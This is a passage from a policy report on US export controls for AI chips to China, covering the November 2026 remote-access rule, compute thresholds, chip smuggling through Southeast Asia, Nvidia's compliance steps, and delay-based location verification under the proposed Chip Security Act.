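Some of that accuracy may be luck. Dean thought China's four largest internet companies alone owned 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2024. A year later, Epoch AI's figure for all Chinese companies was just over 5%. Dean got close to the right total because he allowed for a lot of compute in third countries, but nobody has measured how much of that compute Chinese firms use. If they rent very little, China's true share is closer to 8.5%, and Dean overestimated it by almost half.

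The AI Futures Project's ratio depends on rental in the same way. At the end of 2025, it was about five to one with ChinaTalk's estimate included and eight to one without it.

CFR's forecast avoids this problem because it covered only what Huawei could make. Its deliberately generous figure of 800,000 chips for 2025 matches Epoch AI's later estimate. For 2026, CFR forecast two million chips, while Epoch AI expects 1.5 million.

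Anthropic's two scenarios describe 2028. It cites an estimate that the United States would have 11 times as much compute as China under stronger restrictions. That is close to the ratio at the end of 2025, which was 13 to 1 counting only legal and domestic chips.

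## The November 2026 rule on remote access, and whether it can close the rental route

Chinese companies may have got more compute from offshore rental than from smuggling. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop most of that rental, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect three days later, before the public comment period ends on January 19, 2027. BIS could still change the details.

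The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the text came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which also directed the work, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen this happen before.

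The timing was probably also political. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before over his relationship with Megaspeed's founder, though he has since returned. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

### What needs a licence

The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company a large amount of compute. It does not ban rental contracts. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The same test applies to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo.

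"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as elsewhere in the export rules. BIS also expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so it should still apply when a Chinese user reaches the data centre through a middleman.

Suppose a Japanese neocloud orders 1,000 B200s and plans to rent half of them to a company in Hangzhou. If the server builder knows about the plan, the builder needs a licence before shipping. If the neocloud finds the Chinese customer a year later, the neocloud needs the licence. The chips stay in the same building, but export law treats a change in an item's use or user within one country as a transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a holder who had no part in the original sale.

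US export rules normally exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but foreign-made servers get no such exemption here.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of denial when Chinese companies want to buy H200s for their own sites abroad. Renting may therefore still be easier than buying. It's too early to know how many licences BIS will grant.

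Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also gives chip shipments already under way on November 19 until December 21 to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### How much compute falls below the threshold

The licence requirement applies above 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The table gives the limit for other chips, based on Nvidia's published speeds.

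| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips without a licence | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
| H100 and H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
| B200 | 36,000–40,000 | 300–333 | 37–41 |
| B300 | 54,000–60,000 | 200–222 | 25–27 |

The B300 has a lower limit than the B200, although their 8-bit speeds are about the same, because the B300 is much faster at 4-bit arithmetic and the export rules use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. The fastest version comes in racks of 72 chips, and three racks exceed the limit.

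Every documented rental with a known chip type is far above the threshold. ByteDance's B200s in Norway exceed it at least sixfold, and the 10,000 B300s planned for Tencent in Sydney would exceed it 45 to 50 times. The company whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia may have stayed below the threshold. It rented about 300 servers with chips of an unknown type, and 300 servers of A100s would be just under the threshold.

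The limit of 12 million TPP is very little for training a leading model. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size of the largest in early 2025, has about 130 times as much. Kimi K3 was reportedly trained on 20,000 chips. If those were H200s, they have 26 times as much TPP as the limit, and a cluster at the limit would need more than two years to do what they could do in a month.

But a cluster at the limit is still useful. DeepSeek said it trained V3, its main model of late 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast as H100s except for slower links between chips. A cluster of 757 such chips would take about five months to do the same computing. That would be too slow to keep up with the leaders in 2026, but the cluster could train a smaller model, run many experiments or serve a modest number of users.

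The rule is less clear about how to count compute towards the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work over a network as one. The rule's introduction refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If three unrelated Chinese customers each rent 300 H100s in one building, their total is over the limit, but no single customer is. A cautious provider would add the three rentals together. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and how compute is added up key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

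### The five countries

Another part of the rule applies whether or not a Chinese company will use the chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Department can add more countries. The rule also restores licence requirements for two larger groups of countries, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

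In the five countries, buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need a licence, provided that someone files monthly reports on the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply.

This part of the rule mainly targets smuggling. Until November, every sale in a chain ending with a false buyer in Malaysia might have been legal, and the government had to show what each seller knew. Now a seller that ships there without a required licence breaks the rules, whatever it believed about the buyer. Officials can also use the licence application to check the buyer before the servers leave.

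Trade statistics support the choice of Malaysia and Indonesia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that the value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records as exports to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figure.

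Some of those servers are ordinary machines that need no licence. But the average price in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures is $350,000–450,000 per server, close to the price of an AI server. Nanos and his co-authors value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If most of it was smuggling, it exceeded the $10 billion that Amodei thought would be hard to hide, and it was visible in public records.

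According to the same article, the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At 1.4–2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Epoch AI's median estimate was 466,000 through the end of 2025, so SemiAnalysis either thinks smuggling continued at a high rate in 2026 or disagrees with Epoch AI about the earlier years.

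Smugglers can try countries that are not on the list, such as Japan. Liaw allegedly used a Japanese company to place an order for Shao. None of the main court cases involves Brazil, so it may have been listed to prevent smuggling there before it starts. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. That could persuade governments such as Malaysia's to check more carefully who is using the chips.

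### What Chinese companies could still rent

A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of many unrelated providers and stay under the limit with each one. It would need 27 such rentals to match the cluster that reportedly trained Kimi K3, and more than 1,300 to replace all the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent, about 1.03 million H100 equivalents.

Scattered chips are also of little use for a large training run. Joining the sites into one cluster would probably make them "linked" and put them over the limit. Splitting chips across sites works better for inference (running finished models), since each site can answer its own users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict large training runs more than inference. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That would be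 legal and could keep some of this business going.

Hiding the customer is harder to prevent. The ultimate-parent test catches an obvious subsidiary such as Spring, ByteDance's company in Singapore. It should also catch the Malaysian company that the hard-drive engineers' employer set up, but the provider would have to trace its ownership through an offshore holding company. A start-up that really moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent seems to fall outside the rule, even if its founders and engineers stay in China.

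How the chips are used can also be hard to check. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media company shows each user. BIS says it exempts them because they "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. The exemption lets a company like ByteDance keep running its apps from data centres outside China.

But ByteDance and Alibaba develop leading language models as well as recommender systems, and the same GPUs can run both. A company could rent thousands of chips for recommendations and use them at night to train a language model. That would need a licence, but the provider would have to notice the change. The provider can see how busy the chips are and how much data they exchange, which may offer clues. It usually can't see what a customer is computing without inspecting the customer's software,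 and few customers would agree to that.

The rule is meant to keep Chinese developers away from large clusters, but its biggest gap may be in the United States, which has the most of them. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The licence requirement applies only to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover a chip that stays in Virginia. American authorities could at least inspect such a site or order it to shut down, which they can't do in Johor.

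### Chips already abroad, and what was legal before

The government has less power over chips that data-centre operators already own. An existing provider that keeps serving large Chinese customers without a licence after February 17 would "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips could be ruinous for a neocloud that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation. The threat is weaker for a company that has all the chips it needs and a Chinese tenant on a five-to-seven-year contract, though it would still want spare parts and support.

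The deadline also departs from BIS's earlier position. In June 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS assured genuine data centre operators that they could keep using their advanced chips if they were otherwise following the rules. Some may have signed long contracts with Chinese customers on that understanding.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because Chinese companies already needed licences to buy the same chips. But in 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley concludes that before November 2026 the rules did not stop data centres from serving customers in places where the chips could not be sent. It thinks the new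 rule considerably narrows the earlier position but does not fully reverse it.

Morrison Foerster disputes the rule's claims about past deployments, which matters for companies that rented to Chinese customers in earlier years. If BIS penalised old contracts, providers could cite its 2009 and 2014 opinions. Their defence would be weaker if they had bought the chips under a false description of the user, since lying to an exporter was risky under the old rules too. The dispute matters less for future rentals, because suppliers now know what BIS requires.

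### What suppliers have done so far

Nvidia had begun to limit its customers' Chinese business two weeks before the rule. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), which retells a *Financial Times* report, reports that cloud providers had to do at least 51% of their business with companies not connected to China. Nvidia did not publish this requirement, which applied worldwide, but had its sales staff tell customers in person. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the 51% as a share of revenue and quotes one industry reaction: "It will definitely hurt business".

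Nscale would have failed that test in 2025, when a ByteDance subsidiary provided 73% of its revenue. But a large cloud company could pass it and still rent tens of thousands of chips to Chinese developers. A percentage limit mainly affects small providers that depend on one big Chinese customer.

By then, Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington acted. Downing reported in early November that another legal source of computing power, Nvidia graphics cards slow enough to sell in China, was also running short.

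Once the rule was in force, sellers went further than it required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) says two people told CNBC that sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse to supply a neocloud if any of the capacity will go to Chinese companies. The rule would allow a few hundred chips, and more for recommendations. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia has also started asking neoclouds for a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before allocating any chips.

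Refusing every Chinese tenant is simpler than checking whether each one is under the limit, and it reduces the risk that a seller will later be found to have had "knowledge". It also costs sellers little as long as other customers want the chips. If supply catches up with demand, sellers will have more reason to rent to Chinese tenants who are under the limit, as the rule allows.

The effect on Southeast Asia was quick. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. Some of these customers presumably had no Chinese tenants.

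SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At Datasection's price of about $81,000 per chip for three years, that would pay for about 155,000 chips, or 360,000–390,000 H100e if they were Blackwells. Some of the business may not have involved Chinese customers, and some may resume under a licence. Even so, the figure is several times the documented rentals and makes ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100e easier to believe.

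By that estimate, ending all offshore rental at the end of 2025 would have cut China's share of the world's compute from about 13% to 8.5%. The rule's actual effect will be smaller, because some rental will continue and Chinese companies will look for substitutes. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train their models in China and run them abroad.

Companies that train in China need chips there, and apart from Huawei's, the best ones available are often smuggled. The rule could therefore increase demand for smuggled chips while making them harder to get. It may also have made some chips easier to divert. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have come up for sale since November 19, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Their owners want to sell quickly, and buyers in China have been offering far more than the American price. Reselling these chips within Malaysia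 or Indonesia now requires a licence too, but an owner who has lost a tenant and has a loan to repay may be tempted to sell without checking the buyer carefully.

### Lost business and Beijing's response

Nvidia had defended its sales to foreign clouds, and Egan and Heim at CNAS preferred renting chips to China over selling them. A provider can cut off a tenant, so a rule that drives Chinese developers away from rented Nvidia chips reduces leverage over those developers and gives Huawei more customers.

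The lost sales are probably small for now. By ChinaTalk's estimate, all the compute that Chinese companies rented abroad amounts to less than 5% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. Other customers can take most of those chips. Some sellers will get less for them, though, because rents for B300s fell by about 7% in the month around the rule. Foreign data centres that built their business around Chinese tenants have more to lose than Nvidia. Case-by-case licensing also lets Washington approve some rentals and keep some leverage over Chinese customers.

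China has threatened countermeasures against the rule, according to Stan. During its trade dispute with the United States in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. Retaliation on that scale could cost American companies far more than the lost rental income.

Beijing has kept most of the approved H200s out of China, which is consistent with its objection to the new rule. Blocking imports protects Huawei's home market, while offshore rental gave Chinese labs access to better chips without the chips entering China. The rule takes away that option and lets Washington decide what Chinese companies may do in Malaysia or Japan.

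### The Remote Access Security Act

In early December, Nanos and colleagues listed the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January, among the laws still to come. BIS has now restricted much of the cloud rental the act would cover, but the act's supporters still have good reasons to want a law.

A later administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one introduced it. Four months after issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. A power that Congress had written into law would be harder to take back, although officials could still decline to use it.

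A law would also give BIS a stronger legal basis. The November rule depends on treating a data centre's taking on a new Chinese customer as a transfer of the chips, but BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014 put cloud computing outside the export rules. With clear authority over remote access, BIS would not need that argument and could write rules for chips that never leave the United States, which the November rule does not cover.

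The act would not make evasion much easier to detect. A provider would still have to find out who owns a shell company in Kuala Lumpur, and BIS would still have to detect the provider's mistakes.

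## Location verification: how it works and what it could catch

Checking a chip's location is easier than finding out who is behind the company using it. Location verification means any method of checking that an exported chip is where it is supposed to be. Some methods need an inspector or a camera. The method that has attracted the most interest needs only software and a network of servers, which send each chip a message and time the reply. Congress may soon require some form of location verification for exported AI chips through a bill called the Chip Security Act.

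### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, relies on a security feature that advanced AI chips already have. Each chip holds its own secret key, a long number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that chip, but only the chip can produce it. A check has four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
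2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. A computer close to the server can't answer for a chip elsewhere because it doesn't have the key. It would have to forward the challenge to the chip and wait for the reply, adding a measurable delay.

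Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 3 ms. The signal had at most 1.5 ms to travel each way, and light in fibre covers about 300 km in that time, so the chip is within 300 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China. The chip is probably much closer than 300 km, because it also took some time to sign the number and cables rarely run straight. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about one and a half times its speed in fibre, the signal could have come from no more than 450 km away.

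A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 30 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore. But a chip just across the border in Malaysia could also take 30 ms if the network is congested or its traffic goes through another country. The server can try again later, or other servers can send their own challenges. The owner of a chip in Malaysia can usually get a fast reply to the server eventually, while the owner of a chip in Shenzhen should never be able to. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate further.

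How fast the reply must be depends on how far the server is from China. The distances below are approximate.

| Server location | Distance to the nearest Chinese province | Slowest reply that rules out China |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 19 ms |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 ms |
| Hanoi | 130 km | 1.3 ms |

An ordinary internet connection can easily meet the limit in Singapore, but around Hanoi a server would probably have to be in or next to the data centre.

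IAPS, where Grunewald works, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that delay-based methods are accurate to between 10 km and 1,000 km, depending on the technique and the network. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Feldgoise works, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A 32 km margin is too coarse to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, but catching chips in China requires less precision.

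Satellite positioning is far more accurate, often to within a few metres, but IAPS advises against relying on it because the signals are weak inside buildings and cheap to fake. Locating a chip from nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers has similar security problems and would typically require an extra antenna.

Delay-based verification is only as secure as the chip's key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests, but it is still a proof of concept.

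### From a prototype to a condition of sale

A rudimentary version of the delay-based method has already worked on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Nvidia then confirmed that it was developing its own version, which would time messages between chips and Nvidia's servers and would come to Blackwell chips first. The company offered it as part of optional software for managing large numbers of GPUs, so it was of little use against smugglers, who would not install it.

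Nvidia changed this policy on November 30, 2026. It will require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, a free tool called Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

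Nvidia announced the requirement shortly before Jensen Huang was due to testify in Congress. It also created a post for a compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

Fleet Intelligence combines reply times with telemetry, the operating data that servers send out, and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026)). That shows the software works outside a laboratory, but it is a small share of the market. If everything Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 were B200s, 100,000 GPUs would be about 1% of the total.

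Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. It can enforce the rule by refusing to sell more chips to a neocloud that does not comply. That should work on a company that plans to keep growing, but not on one set up to place a few large orders and disappear. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in not discovering that a big customer is a smuggler, so BIS would have good reason to want its own access to the results. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

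Running such a system would not cost much. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the basic software stored on the chip, would cost under $1 million, and that the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The earlier IAPS report gave a lower estimate, that setting up a software-only system and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. Even at the highest estimate, checking a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip per year, and each chip sells for $25,000 or more.

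### Inspectors, cameras and returned chips

*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares the options. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a useful method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and delay-based verification currently meet all four criteria. He and his colleagues rejected mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and network mapping. All five fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

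Avellar and Grunewald also rated the main methods. The table puts their ratings next to CSET's verdicts.

| Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Intrusiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Meets CSET's four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Low | – |
| On-site inspection | High | High | Yes |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Moderate, only during set-up | No |
| Guided video tour | Medium | Moderate | No |
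| Random return of chips | High | Moderate | No |
| Delay-based verification | High | Low | Yes |

On-site inspectors start by comparing a random sample of machines with the data centre's list of serial numbers. Since the replica servers in the Super Micro case had convincing labels, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works. For stronger proof, a chip can sign a challenge while the inspector watches, which a replica could not do.

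Inspectors also need to know what should be at the site. BIS's records show how much a company has received over time, but not what it has now. BIS requires some approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and could require the same of others.

Video is cheaper because nobody has to travel. A data centre could install fixed cameras, or an employee could carry a camera under an auditor's direction. But the data centre could send a fake feed, and AI can now generate one in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors make unpredictable requests, such as asking an employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras could carry digital certificates and film one another, so that any tampering would be recorded.

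The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses tamper-resistant cameras to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. In the 1980s, the IAEA relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities in Iraq and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, a chip inspector who visits only the declared data centre will learn that chips are missing but not where they went.

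CNAS proposes having owners mail in randomly chosen chips, so that inspectors need not travel to them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving an owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a US embassy or another American office nearby. This should not disrupt a data centre much. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year, which would be 4,500 in a fleet of a million. By CNAS's method, 460 random checks a year would probably reveal if 10,000 of those million chips were missing, and would add about a tenth to the number removed each year. Checks may disrupt newer machines more, since taking one chip out of a 72-chip rack is probably harder than taking one out of an eight-chip server.

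CSET disagrees most with Avellar and Grunewald about returns. Avellar and Grunewald rate them highly but recognise that an owner might send a replica or a different chip with a swapped serial number. Embassies would therefore need secure storage and trained staff. Having the staff also switch the chip on and get it to sign a challenge would remove much of the security problem, but every participating embassy would then need special equipment.

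US authorities have also hidden location trackers in shipments of advanced chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the shipments included products from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD. The authorities use trackers only in selected shipments already under investigation, and the evidence can help build criminal cases (Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*). Unlike delay-based verification, a tracker can follow a server while it is switched off in a lorry. But investigators have to suspect the shipment first, and smugglers have reason to search for trackers now that the practice is public.

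CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each of the two methods that met its criteria would detect per dollar. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not beat delay-based verification in any scenario. This is unsurprising because an extra message costs almost nothing, while an extra visit requires a plane ticket and several days' work. The simulations can't show how smugglers would respond, though, and Feldgoise says the amount of smuggling these checks would deter is "unknowable".

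CSET's *Export Controls* page summarises the recommendation as a delay-based system with a small number of physical inspections. The two work well together because inspectors can use the automatic checks to decide where to go.

### What BIS can afford to check

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that "right now, there's no reliable way" for BIS to know where chips end up (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes much of the difficulty of stopping smugglers to BIS's extremely constrained resources.

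The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, more than double its 2025 budget. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap, partly because the agency's technology is out of date. BIS also has to hire and train people before it can use the money, and the November 2026 rule has given its staff more licence applications to process.

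Automated checks suit an agency with so few officers. If BIS's six officers for most of Asia each visited two data centres a week, they would make about 600 visits a year, and they also have other controlled goods to inspect. A landmark server can check every chip in those data centres every day. Exporters or chip designers would pay for most of the system, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could also accredit private auditors to do some of the inspections.

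Automated checks can produce more leads than investigators have time to follow. Suppose there are a million chips abroad, smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them, and 1% of the others fail to reply in time because of repairs, storage or network trouble. That gives 9,900 false alarms, nearly one for every diverted chip. Looking at sites instead of single chips would help a lot. A few slow replies from a large data centre probably mean ordinary faults, while 3,000 new chips from one order that never reply would justify a visit.

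### The Chip Security Act from 2025 to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, the original version would have required "chip security mechanisms" in high-performance AI chips before export. These could include location checks through a server or software that confirms a chip's identity. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted or tampered with a chip.

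The White House was also interested in location tracking for AI chips. Kratsios, its science and technology director, discussed the idea with Bloomberg in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, to the extent practicable, "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been diverted to a destination of concern. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a paper that supports the bill, companies would also have to notify the department when a chip moves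 or turns up somewhere other than its licensed location.

The committee's version allows the verification mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits, so it does not require delay-based verification. The Commerce Department would decide what is good enough. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post, Rehman (2026), who says he or she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date can prepare for it, as the Super Micro case suggests. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, and notes that they were shorter in the 2025 version. The department could fix both problems by requiring short-notice inspections and acting before the deadline.

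In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They also moved to add the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

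Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

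Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". CSET found that inventory software is not secure enough, because the owner of the chips largely controls what the software reports. If the Commerce Department accepts such software on its own, smugglers could meet the requirement with false records, which they already keep.

### "Potentially infeasible"

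The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill in the House, told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

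Foster's account is second-hand, and he wants the bill to pass. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use software that times replies from their chips. It very probably would not have done that if the basic method did not work.

The association's other criticisms are harder to dismiss. Nvidia has run the software on more than 100,000 GPUs, but mostly for customers who chose to install it and had no reason to cheat. Nobody has published a large test against people who were trying to defeat it. IAPS thinks skilled and well-funded opponents could still manipulate delay-based methods. It also thinks combining these methods with a central register of chips would make large-scale cheating impractical for most groups other than governments.

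Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale", because chips sit inside servers in complicated, often opaque data centres, and tracking them would require a lot of infrastructure and international cooperation. This would be a strong objection to a system that tried to follow every chip from building to building. Confirming that a chip is outside China is much easier, since it requires only an occasional reply from the chip that arrives fast enough.

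### Privacy, trust and back doors

Some critics fear that location checks would let Washington spy on the companies that buy American chips. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, replies that the software would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not which models a customer trains or what data it processes. Nvidia and data-centre operators already collect more revealing information, such as each chip's temperature and power use.

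This answers most of the privacy objection, but location data from many chips together can reveal more. IAPS points out that regulators could use it to detect large clusters and roughly estimate the size of the models trained there. A foreign company might reasonably not want a US agency to know that. Under the bill, companies would report where their chips are, so the government would not have to collect the data itself. Limits on how long anyone may keep the data would also help.

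The Center for AI Safety says that location verification requires neither a "back door" (a hidden way into a device) nor a "kill switch" (a way to disable it remotely). This seems technically right, because answering the server's challenge gives the server no control over the chip. The center adds that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are, and that data centres with no internet connection could use on-site audits instead.

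IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip would stop working or slow down if nobody could verify its location. The bill would not require this, but foreign buyers may still worry that a later Congress will, because they will use chips bought in 2027 for years. A firmware update that reaches every exported chip could also contain a security flaw, so outside experts would need to examine it.

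CSIS asks whether technical controls can replace ordinary enforcement without damaging trust in American technology. If buyers come to see American chips as surveillance devices, some will look for alternatives. Huawei would like to supply them, but it makes too few chips to take much of the foreign market soon. Location checks might help some buyers. IAPS argues that good verification would reduce the need for broad bans and licence requirements, like those that now apply to Malaysia and Singapore. An honest data centre operator in Johor might prefer responding to a few location checks a day to waiting months for a licence.

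### Chips that never report

Delay-based verification works only after someone installs the chip and connects it to a network. A server in a warehouse or on a ship can't reply, so the method can't detect a diversion while it is happening. Many of the servers in the Super Micro case may never have been switched on in Southeast Asia.

But a missing report is suspicious if someone expects one. With the register of exported chips that CNAS proposed, BIS could require each chip to check in from its declared location within, say, 60 days of delivery. Company-1 allegedly kept buying servers for about two years. Under such a deadline, the first large batch's failure to report would have raised suspicion within months, and BIS could have stopped later shipments. The replica servers could not have checked in for the real ones because they did not work.

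The check-in would also have helped account for Megaspeed's missing GPUs. If those chips had been able to respond to a location check, Megaspeed could have proved in a day that they were all in Malaysia. A failure to do so would have been much stronger evidence that some were elsewhere than an incomplete inventory is.

Some smuggled chips would never have been on the register, because the committee's bill covers chips that go abroad. Hao Global sent chips to China from the United States, and a smuggler who claims to be buying servers for use in Texas does not declare a foreign location for them. Chip designers could reduce this gap by putting the same firmware on every chip, which would probably be simpler for them, but someone would still have to check on chips sold to American customers.

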